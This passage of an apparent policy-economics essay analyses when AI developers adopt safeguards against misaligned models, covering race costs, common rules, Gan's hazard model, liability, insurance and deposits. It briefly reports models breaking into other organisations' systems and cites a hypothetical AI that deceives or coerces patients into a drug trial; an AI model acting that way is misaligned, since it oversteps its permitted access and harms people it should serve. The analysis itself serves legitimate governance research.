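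The August delays are the better test of whether a developer will slow down alone. By the time OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's leaders had called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported the idea. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI may have expected its rivals to slow down too, or expected that its own restraint would improve its position with the government. Anthropic's six-week delay in November also came after its leaders' call for an industry slowdown.

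Even in August, OpenAI had reasons to delay that the running example leaves out:

- **Its own rules.** Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, so proceeding would have meant publicly breaking a commitment.
- **Smaller incidents.** Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions. If the safeguard in the running example also saved the developer $10 billion in expected losses of this kind, it would cancel out the race cost and return the threshold to 0.8 percent.
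- **A secure lead.** OpenAI may have thought that a few weeks would make little difference to its position. If the chance of losing the lead were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the race cost would be $0.5 billion and the threshold 2.8 percent.
- **Misuse.** Astra's hacking ability would have been dangerous in the hands of criminals even if the model was perfectly aligned, so the delay did not depend only on OpenAI's credence in misalignment.

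OpenAI's delays therefore count against the strongest version of the account, that no developer will accept a serious delay unless its rivals do. They are compatible with the weaker claim that competition raises the threshold, because a company can meet even a high threshold when it has seen its own models break into other organizations' systems. Public announcements are also a biased sample, because companies have good reasons to publicize a delay and few to publicize a safeguard they considered and rejected.

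### Telling a high threshold from a low credence

A developer's decision shows only whether its credence was above or below its threshold. Four developers facing the choice in the running example illustrate how little one can infer from this.

| Race cost | Threshold | Credence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 percent | 0.5 percent | Refuse |
| $10 billion | 41 percent | 30 percent | Refuse |
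| None | 0.8 percent | 1 percent | Adopt |
| $10 billion | 41 percent | 50 percent | Adopt |

An outside observer couldn't tell the two refusals apart. But if both probability estimates are accurate, the developer with no race cost deprives society of only $0.3 billion in expected net benefit, while the other deprives it of nearly $150 billion.

Observing the same developer over time helps somewhat. If it adopts a safeguard when a rival slows down, without having learned anything new about its own model, its threshold has probably fallen. But if the two companies train their models in similar ways, the rival's delay may also serve as a warning, raising the developer's credence as well as lowering its race cost. Anthropic's appendix avoids some of this difficulty because the company stated in advance how its decisions would depend on its competitors.

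A record made before each decision would be more informative. It would need to include the developer's credence in misalignment, the safeguard's expected effect, the developer's own loss in a catastrophe, and the safeguard's cost, with the race cost listed separately. Suppose the developer in the running example had recorded a credence of 5 percent. The safeguard would then be worth $1.25 billion to the developer, which is more than the $0.2 billion it costs to run but far less than the $10.2 billion total once the race cost is included. An outsider could see that the developer refused the safeguard because of competition, not because it doubted the danger.

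In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it considers the industry-wide danger high and proceeds partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. These requirements would help an outsider judge a claim about replacement risk, but Anthropic doesn't have to give a numerical probability of misalignment or estimate how much business it would lose by waiting.

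OpenAI commits to documenting the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends safeguards. The committee considers a model's capabilities, the threats it creates, the quality of the safeguards and the danger from other companies' models. Commercial cost is not a listed factor, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the committee's advice. Their explanation for rejecting a recommended safeguard would be the most revealing document.

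A developer that wanted to avoid a safeguard could also report a low credence in such records instead of admitting that it feared its rivals. Anthropic's old policy similarly gave it a reason not to declare a model dangerous. A regulator could make such misreporting harder by asking for the original estimates of staff who test the models and have no part in the commercial decision, along with any later changes and the reasons for them.

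## Which parts of the gap a policy has to remove

Two things raise the developer's threshold in the running example. The developer counts only 5 percent of the loss in a catastrophe, and it expects to lose $10 billion to rivals if it adopts the safeguard alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats uncounted harm to outsiders and competitive pressure as separate problems.

A policy could remove either cause or both. Making the developer pay for all the damage would raise the share of damage it counts to 100 percent. A common rule, which binds every competing developer, would remove the race cost because no rival could get ahead by skipping the safeguard. The table compares the results with society's threshold of 0.44 percent.

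| Condition | Developer's threshold | Credences at which the developer and society disagree | Largest expected loss to society from the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 41 percent | 0.44 to 41 percent (developer refuses) | $202 billion |
| Developer counts the full loss, race continues | 2.04 percent | 0.44 to 2.04 percent (developer refuses) | $8 billion |
| Common rule, developer counts 5 percent of the loss | 0.8 percent | 0.44 to 0.8 percent (developer refuses) | $1.8 billion |
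| Both | 0.04 percent | 0.04 to 0.44 percent (developer adopts) | $2 billion |

The last column shows the cost of the worst mistake. Without a policy, a developer with a credence just under 41 percent refuses a safeguard that would cost society $2.2 billion and prevent $204 billion of expected damage.

The effects of the two causes multiply. The race cost makes the safeguard 51 times as expensive for the developer, and because the developer ignores 95 percent of the loss, the safeguard is worth only a twentieth as much to it. Together they raise the threshold from 0.04 percent to 41 percent (0.04 × 51 × 20). Removing only the race cost would lower the threshold to about 0.8 percent, and removing only the second cause would lower it to about 2 percent.

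Under a common rule, the developer would reach society's threshold if it counted about 9 percent of the loss instead of 5 percent. If the race continued, it would have to count a loss of $46 trillion, more than four times the total damage. In this example, even making the developer pay for all the damage wouldn't close the gap without a common rule.

The common rule leaves a larger gap when the catastrophe is larger. With $100 trillion of damage, the developer's threshold would stay at 0.8 percent while society's fell to 0.044 percent. A developer that counted the full $100 trillion would have a threshold of 0.2 percent, even with the race cost.

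The 0.8 percent is the credence at which the developer would want a common rule requiring the safeguard. A regulator could impose the rule at society's threshold instead. The developer's threshold would then affect how hard the developer resisted the rule, but not whether the rule applied.

### Why doing both overshoots

With both policies in place, the developer's threshold is only an eleventh of society's. At a credence of 0.2 percent, for example, the safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected damage and costs the developer $0.2 billion, so the developer adopts it. But users lose another $2 billion, which leaves society $1.2 billion worse off. If the developer also had to count the users' losses, its cost would be $2.2 billion and its threshold would be 0.44 percent, the same as society's.

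*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) describes a case where this problem doesn't arise. In its model, a developer liable for all the harm its AI causes makes the best choice for society, as long as no limit on liability reduces what it pays. The developer is a monopolist that charges each household exactly what the AI is worth to that household, so it loses in revenue whatever users would lose from a delay. If the developer in the running example kept only 8 percent of the benefit, the safeguard would cost it $0.36 billion and its threshold with both policies would be 0.07 percent.

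Economists have studied a similar overshoot in pollution policy. In 1969 James Buchanan argued that a company with few competitors already produces less than is best for society, so charging it for all its pollution could make it cut output too far. The Microeconomic Insights article *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* summarizes a test of this argument by Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan, who modeled the US cement industry. When each ton of carbon did $45 of damage, the best carbon tax was only $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 on the coasts, because a higher coastal tax would move production to foreign plants that didn't pay it. Taxing imports as well raised the best coastal tax to $25, still well below the damage.

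Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied to Buchanan in 1984 that the benefits of a full pollution tax would probably far exceed such losses. Their argument fits the running example, where the overshoot costs society at most the $2 billion that users lose. The argument would be weaker for a safeguard that delayed medical advances. If users lost $50 billion, society's threshold would be about 10 percent, but the developer would still adopt the safeguard at 0.04 percent.

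### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers choose to go and derives the incentive to race from that model instead of assuming a race cost.

Three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. It chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three spend 50 percent on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan interprets this danger as misalignment. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three.

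Slower development gives safety research more time. In Gan's baseline, a year of that research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. But developers also spend longer at each stage with dangerous models in use, so delay helps only if the extra research lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and adds up these rates over the takeoff period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a total hazard of 12 percent, which is an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Whether a developer accepts another month of delay depends on five quantities:

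| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Fall in total hazard when every developer takes one more month | 8.3 percent when all spend 50 percent on capability research |
| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later | 0.25 percent |
| κ | Contest sensitivity, which measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the commercial prize | 0.075 |
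| π | The prize as a share of the developers' combined value at the end | 0.5 |

Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, so a lead of one year multiplies them by about 2.5. (Tan used π for something else, the probability of alignment.) The hurdle follows in three steps:

1. If one developer takes an extra month, total hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because its rivals are as dangerous as before.
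2. The month costs that developer *r* because its payoff arrives later, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because it is less likely to win the prize.
3. The developer accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying by *N* gives the condition ***V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π**.

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so total hazard falls by the full *V* and nobody's odds of winning change. The threshold is then *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. A racing developer therefore needs a month's delay to provide 33 times as much safety as it would need to under a common rule.

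A hurdle of 8.3 percent means that a racing developer will accept a month of delay only if it reduces total hazard by at least 0.083. The model has no separate probability that an AI is misaligned, so these percentages are not credences, and the 8.3 percent isn't comparable with the developer's threshold of 41 percent in the running example. The only similarity is that a higher figure makes the developer turn down more safety.

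### How much danger each cause adds

Part of the racing hurdle comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which is that each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals' money. The rest comes from the contest for the prize. Gan calculates what would happen if either were absent.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
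|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| No hazard externality | 2.75 percent | 3.1 percent | about 37 months | 33 percent |
| No contest | 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Coordination under a common rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Coordination lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. The contest's share of that gap depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability by 63 points, which is 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and then removing the contest lowers it by the remaining 27 points, which is 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

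The order matters because the contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle while the hazard externality is present, but 2.5 points once it is gone. A developer that counts only a third of the danger from its own speed gives every private benefit of going faster, including a better chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

The running example has the same feature in a more extreme form. The two policies together lower the developer's threshold from 41 to 0.04 percent. The common rule accounts for 98 percent of this fall if it comes first, but 5 percent if the developer already counts the full loss. A policymaker therefore learns little from the share of the problem attributed to competition, and more from an estimate of how much danger would remain after a particular policy.

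In Gan's baseline, removing the contest alone leaves a 12 percent probability of catastrophe, and removing the hazard externality alone leaves 33 percent. The ranking reverses when Gan fits the model to a smaller danger, a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which lowers the racing hurdle to 1.7 percent a month. Removing the contest alone then leaves about 10 percent, and removing the hazard externality alone leaves 8 percent. In this case, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second.

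The size of the benefit also depends on how long a common rule can last. To reach a 6 percent probability of catastrophe in the baseline, developers have to cut capability research almost to nothing and stretch the takeoff period to nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of that period by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable probability would be 47 percent.

### One developer's restraint

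Gan finds that if one of the three developers adopts the coordinated research share of 0.06 percent while its rivals remain free to choose, the rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. A developer that cuts its share to 5 or 10 percent achieves 28 or 30 percent of the reduction from binding everyone to the same share.

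Most of the shortfall comes from danger that the other developers continue to create. If they had kept their research at 50 percent, the probability would have fallen only to about 61 percent. Their response lowers the probability a little further, but that response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller relative to what each developer keeps anyway, the other developers would react to a small amount of restraint by speeding up.

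Even so, an 18-percentage-point fall in the probability of catastrophe would be worth $1.8 trillion to society if the catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage. Gan's result is a good reason to prefer a common rule, but it doesn't justify dismissing restraint by one developer where a common rule is unavailable.

### Spending more on safety

A regulator might require every developer to devote more computing power to safety without restricting speed. Gan tests this by raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. Developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all the computing power they have left, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the probability would be 4 percent.

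Developers speed up because safety research has reduced the remaining danger. Another month of delay then prevents less harm and no longer clears the 8.3 percent hurdle. The same happens when Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive. At an unchanged speed, this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent, but racing developers increase their research share to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, the faster race still cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

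In the running example, a response of this kind by developers would reduce the safeguard's effect, *d*. If it offset 30 percent of the benefit, *d* would fall from 5 to 3.5 percentage points, and society's threshold would rise from 0.44 to 0.63 percent. The safeguard would still be worthwhile for most of the credences that people argue about.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger but does not slow the race.

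Apart from a common rule, only having every developer publish its capability findings immediately would remove both the contest and the hazard externality in the model. No developer could then get ahead, and each would raise everyone's danger and everyone's progress in the same proportion, so developers would choose the coordinated pace on their own. Gan notes that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some research private and that foreign rivals could also use the findings.

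### Assumptions behind the numbers

Gan's figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent probability and the three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and calls the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment highly uncertain. The direction of Gan's results stays the same under many other inputs. Removing the contest as the first step closes 69 to 96 percent of the gap when the inputs vary one at a time.

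A deeper problem is that Gan assumes racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ to produce that behavior. The model therefore can't be used to test whether competition makes real developers hurry. They might hurry because they think the danger is small. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push capability research above 50 percent of computing power even without competition. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are between 5 and 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

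The model also holds safety spending fixed, unlike the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan needs this restriction because the developers' payoffs don't include revenue from customers. Without the restriction, developers in the model would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research, which real companies would not do.

Each developer also keeps the same research share throughout, so it can't respond when a rival slows down. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can stop permanently at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from pulling ahead of a rival that stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may instead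 race until disaster occurs. Gan's estimate of what one developer's restraint achieves may therefore be too low for an industry where developers can quickly verify what their rivals are doing.

Finally, the common rule under Gan's coordination maximizes only the developers' combined payoff. It leaves out the damage to everyone else and the benefits that customers lose by waiting. The hazard externality likewise includes only the financial risk to other developers, so removing it would not make developers count the harm to the public.

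Developers acting jointly can be more or less cautious than is best for society. If three developers in the running example would each lose $500 billion in any catastrophe and chose their safeguards jointly, they would count $1.5 trillion of the loss and have a threshold of 0.27 percent. This is below society's 0.44 percent because they would ignore what users lose from the safeguards. If the catastrophe did $100 trillion of damage, the developers' joint threshold would still be 0.27 percent, about six times society's 0.044 percent.

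## Liability, insurance and taxes

Liability law makes a developer pay for harm it causes, so it can raise the share of the harm that the developer counts, but only up to what the developer can pay. In the running example, the developer counts a loss of $500 billion, which gives a threshold of 41 percent. If that loss consisted entirely of legal damages and victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the developer would count $250 billion and its threshold would be 82 percent. Reliable courts would bring the threshold back to 41 percent, but no lower if the developer has only $500 billion.

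Several other instruments could bring it down further.

| Instrument | How it works | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a smaller accident, a court also charges the developer for the catastrophe it risked | Counted share |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer must hold cover for harm it couldn't pay for itself | Counted share |
| Collateral | The developer deposits money before release and can lose it | Counted share |
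| Prize-sharing | The winner of the race gives part of its gains to the others | Race cost |
| Risk tax | The developer pays in advance for the expected harm to others | Counted share |
| Safety subsidy | The government pays for part of the safeguard | Safeguard's cost |

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its model causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

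If a safeguard removes only part of the danger, the probability in the Hand formula is the part it removes, *p* × *d*, and the formula becomes *C* < *p* × *d* × *L*, which is society's break-even rule. A court with accurate figures would find the developer negligent for skipping the safeguard if the credence in misalignment was above 0.44 percent. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets the same standard for precautions that come in degrees, which is that a person should spend more on care until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

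Negligence can give a developer a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Suppose again that the $500 billion is all legal damages. If the model is misaligned, the safeguard cuts the developer's chance of having to pay from 10 to 5 percent under strict liability. Under negligence it cuts that chance to zero, because a careful developer owes nothing even if a catastrophe happens. The safeguard is therefore worth $50 billion to the developer instead of $25 billion, and the threshold falls from 41 to 20 percent. Without rivals, it falls from 0.8 percent to 0.44 percent, the lowest credence at which a court would find the developer negligent.

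Shavell proves a general version of this result, in which a negligence rule can produce the right amount of care even from someone who couldn't pay for all the harm, but the proof treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money. One reason is that victims can't claim money already spent on care, which makes care effectively cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In the running example, this discount is at most 5 percent, because the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguard in place is at most 5 percent.

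The drawback of a negligence rule is that it gives a careful developer no reason to count the remaining danger when deciding whether to release a model. At a credence of 10 percent, a model with the safeguard still has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $50 billion. A developer that had met the legal standard would not be liable for any of that loss.

Courts may also apply the formula badly. They would have to estimate the probability of misalignment and the effect of the safeguard from evidence held mostly by the developer, after a catastrophe has made the danger look obvious. They could also disagree about what counts as the burden. A court that counted only the $0.2 billion the developer spends would require the safeguard at credences as low as 0.04 percent, while one that added the race cost to the full $2.2 billion would excuse the developer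 at any credence below 2.44 percent.

Another difficulty is that US law recognizes only some precautions. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that victims must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented their injury, and that declining to build or deploy the model doesn't count as one. A victim might therefore lose a case over a release that should never have happened, even if they could win one over missing monitoring.

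Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers strict liability for this reason. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Noema*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect by making insurance more expensive.

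### Companies that can't pay

Strict liability gives a developer too little incentive to invest in safeguards if the damage could exceed what the developer owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for someone too poor to pay a court judgment. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm just like one that causes $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on running it safely.

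Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the developer in the running example, the share would be 95 percent. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer who can't cover the harm will buy no insurance.

### Punitive damages for near misses

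In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which nobody could collect compensation. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier. A misaligned model may cause a smaller accident first, and a court could then add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

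Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they become ill and sue. The incident exposes the system's misalignment without causing a disaster, but the developer couldn't have known that the outcome would be so mild. If releasing the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of all human lives, or $80 billion if eight billion lives are valued at $80,000 trillion.

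Each victim's punitive award would be

*N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

where *N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect, *C*ₚ is this victim's ordinary compensation and *C*ₜ is the total compensation that the developer should have expected to owe to all victims. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halved the risk of this accident would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and lower if they would do less. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all such accidents.

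In the running example, the developer leaves $9.5 trillion of the loss uncounted. If near misses are all alike and 100 times as common as catastrophes, the charge for each near miss is $95 billion, which a company with $500 billion could pay. A developer that could pay every such charge would count the full loss, and its threshold would fall to 2.04 percent even in a race.

But the developer might not be able to pay for every near miss. Without the safeguard, a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so at this ratio it would cause ten near misses on average. The developer could pay for only five. If near misses happened at random, the safeguard would save the developer only about $89 billion on average, because bankruptcy would often limit its losses. The developer's threshold would be about 12 percent, much lower than 41 percent but still far above society's.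 The proposal works better for a model with a lower chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned. If that chance were 1 percent, for example, the developer would expect one near miss and could almost always pay.

A court could also misapply the formula and set damages far too low. Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected compensation but suggests estimating it from the harm that the system has actually done. At a credence of 1 percent, *N* is $9.5 billion. If the court divided this among the near misses that actually occurred, the developer would pay $9.5 billion in total, but only in the 1 percent of cases where its model was misaligned. Its expected payment would be about $95 million, a hundredth of the harm that the damages were supposed to cover. To avoid this, the court has to divide by the number of near misses expected before release, when misalignment was still unlikely.

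Estimating *N* is harder. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular kinds of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum, since the tests would miss some dangers. The jury would have to use the probability a reasonable person would have estimated before release, ignoring what the accident later revealed.

Developers might respond by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this and relies on *E*ₚ to limit it, since an accident that is easy to prevent on its own would bring a smaller charge. He also accepts that the proposal would have little deterrent effect if developers expected near misses to be rare. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe, so near misses can happen, but nobody knows how many to expect for each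 catastrophe.

The legal obstacles are substantial. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Under a statute, developers would also know about the charge in advance, whereas courts can only decide cases as they arise, which may be too slow if AI advances quickly. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

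### Compulsory insurance

A government can instead require developers to insure against damage they couldn't pay for. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. This person expects to pay $1,000 without insurance. Compulsory cover of $500,000 would carry a $5,000 premium, which makes an activity that isn't worth its danger less attractive. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected damages without insurance.

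Suppose the developer in the running example had to buy $500 billion of cover in addition to its own $500 billion, and the insurer cut the premium in proportion to the danger the safeguard removed. The developer would then count $1 trillion in its decision, and its threshold would fall from 41 to 20 percent. Insurance can also help when a developer's credence is too low, because the premium depends on what the insurer believes. Weil values having the insurer as a second, more cautious decision-maker when a developer underrates the danger or expects no near misses.

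If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory insurance may weaken a company's incentive to take it, because the company has less to lose from an accident. Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets can then be better, although this excludes some companies whose work is worth the risk. An insurer of AI developers could probably check that a monitor was running, but would find it harder to judge how thoroughly a developer had looked for signs of misalignment.

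*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. They can inspect companies, charge risky ones more or refuse to insure them, and pay for safety research, but these efforts have to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers have sometimes failed at this by underpricing risks to win business or by rewarding superficial compliance. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects insurance to be most useful against catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because companies' customers do little to punish them for such accidents.

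Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind, and Trout thinks a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear without government intervention. Munich Re and some specialist firms insure smaller losses from AI errors. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm from generative AI.

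Trout recommends a narrow requirement that the few largest developers insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because the risk would stay within the company. If three developers worth $500 billion each insured one another fully and based premiums on each member's safeguards, each would count $1.5 trillion in potential losses when choosing its safeguards. The threshold in the running example would then be 14 percent in a race and 0.27 percent without one.

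The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 supplemented the private insurance of American nuclear plants with a government promise to pay for further damage. In 1975 Congress amended the act to make plant operators share the cost of one another's accidents. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, all the operators contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, but the cap on their liability lowers the counted share. If AI developers could lose at most $16 billion, they would count no more than 0.16 percent of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the threshold in the running example would be at least 25 percent even without rivals.

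### Evidence from Texas oil wells

Companies can sometimes avoid paying for damage they cause by going bankrupt. The effect of making them insure against such damage is easier to measure in the oil industry. Operators are supposed to seal their wells when production ends, but a small company can go bankrupt and leave the state with "orphan" wells that may pollute groundwater. A Texas law passed in 2001 required every oil and gas producer to provide a bond or similar guarantee, which the state could use if the company failed to clean up.

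Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measures the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. The rule applied to each company from its first annual license renewal after March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, and companies couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare the output of companies that were already covered with that of similar companies that were not yet covered. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* also uses neighboring Louisiana, which didn't introduce the rule at that time, to check that a national change in the industry didn't cause the results.

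| Outcome in Texas | Change after the reform |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells left by departing companies, per lease | Down 65 percent |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25 percent |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent (51 percent when compared with Louisiana) |
| Companies leaving the industry in a year | Up from 9 to 15 percent |

The smallest companies reacted most. In the year the rule took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth left the industry, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. Part of the improvement came because companies with the worst records left, and larger, safer companies took over most of their production. The difference between small and large companies supports the judgment-proof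 explanation, because large companies already had enough assets to pay for their damage. The blowout figures are less conclusive because they compare whole states over time rather than individual companies.

In Texas, a company with 100 wells posted a bond of only $250,000, or $2,500 a well, although sealing a well cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. So a guarantee can be useful even if it covers only about a tenth of the cost. But the bonds did not solve the problem, as Texas still had more than 10,000 orphan wells in 2025 (Mother Jones, 2025).

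Companies also passed on their obligations. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, study hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and find that low-revenue wells often pass to companies with less revenue. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) finds that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later. An AI developer might similarly place a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, so an insurance requirement would have to cover the parent company as well.

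Insurers could price the Texas risk because oil companies had long records of accidents and violations, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Like a small driller, the developer in the running example has assets worth far less than the damage it might cause, but a bond for a tenth of that damage would be $1 trillion.

### Collateral before release

Tan proposes that a developer deposit money before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), because nobody could collect the money after human extinction. In Tan's model of a race between two competitors, π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, *V* is the prize, *I* is the cost of deployment and *R* is what each competitor loses in a catastrophe. Let *K* be the deposit, which only the leader can lose.

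1. Leading is now worth π*V* − (1 − π)(*R* + *K*) − *I*.
2. Following is still worth −(1 − π)*R*.
3. The difference is π*V* − *I* − (1 − π)*K*, so a larger deposit makes leading less attractive.
4. For the two competitors together, deployment is worth π*V* − *I* − 2(1 − π)*R*.
5. The last two expressions are equal when ***K* = 2*R***.

In the earlier example (a $500 billion prize, an equal loss for each competitor, a 40 percent chance of alignment and almost free deployment), a deposit above $333 billion would stop either competitor from wanting to lead. The full deposit would be $1 trillion, and each would then deploy only for a prize above $1.5 trillion. But that deposit covers only the competitors' losses. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage in total, the deposit would have to be $10 trillion to cover everyone's.

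Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the proposal as most useful for survivable disasters, where even a partial deposit would help. But a deposit from the developer's own $500 billion adds nothing to its loss in a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. A deposit raises the counted share only if the money comes from outside investors, who would demand a higher return from a riskier developer, or if the developer loses the deposit in cases where it would otherwise lose nothing.

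In Tan's practical version, the developer forfeits the deposit if it releases the AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the AGI is misaligned. This doesn't match the formula, in which the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI is misaligned. Because the loss is certain, it is a stronger deterrent, and a deposit of just over $200 billion would be enough in the example. But the deposit then only enforces certification, so the scheme depends on how well the certifier can detect misalignment. A country or company that expected AGI to give it complete dominance might also accept the loss.

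### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy reduces the race cost by giving the follower a share *S* of the prize. Leading then brings (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I* more than following. If the competitors split the prize equally, neither gains by going first. The smallest share that makes them wait as long as is best for both is

*S* = (1 − π)*R* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*R*)

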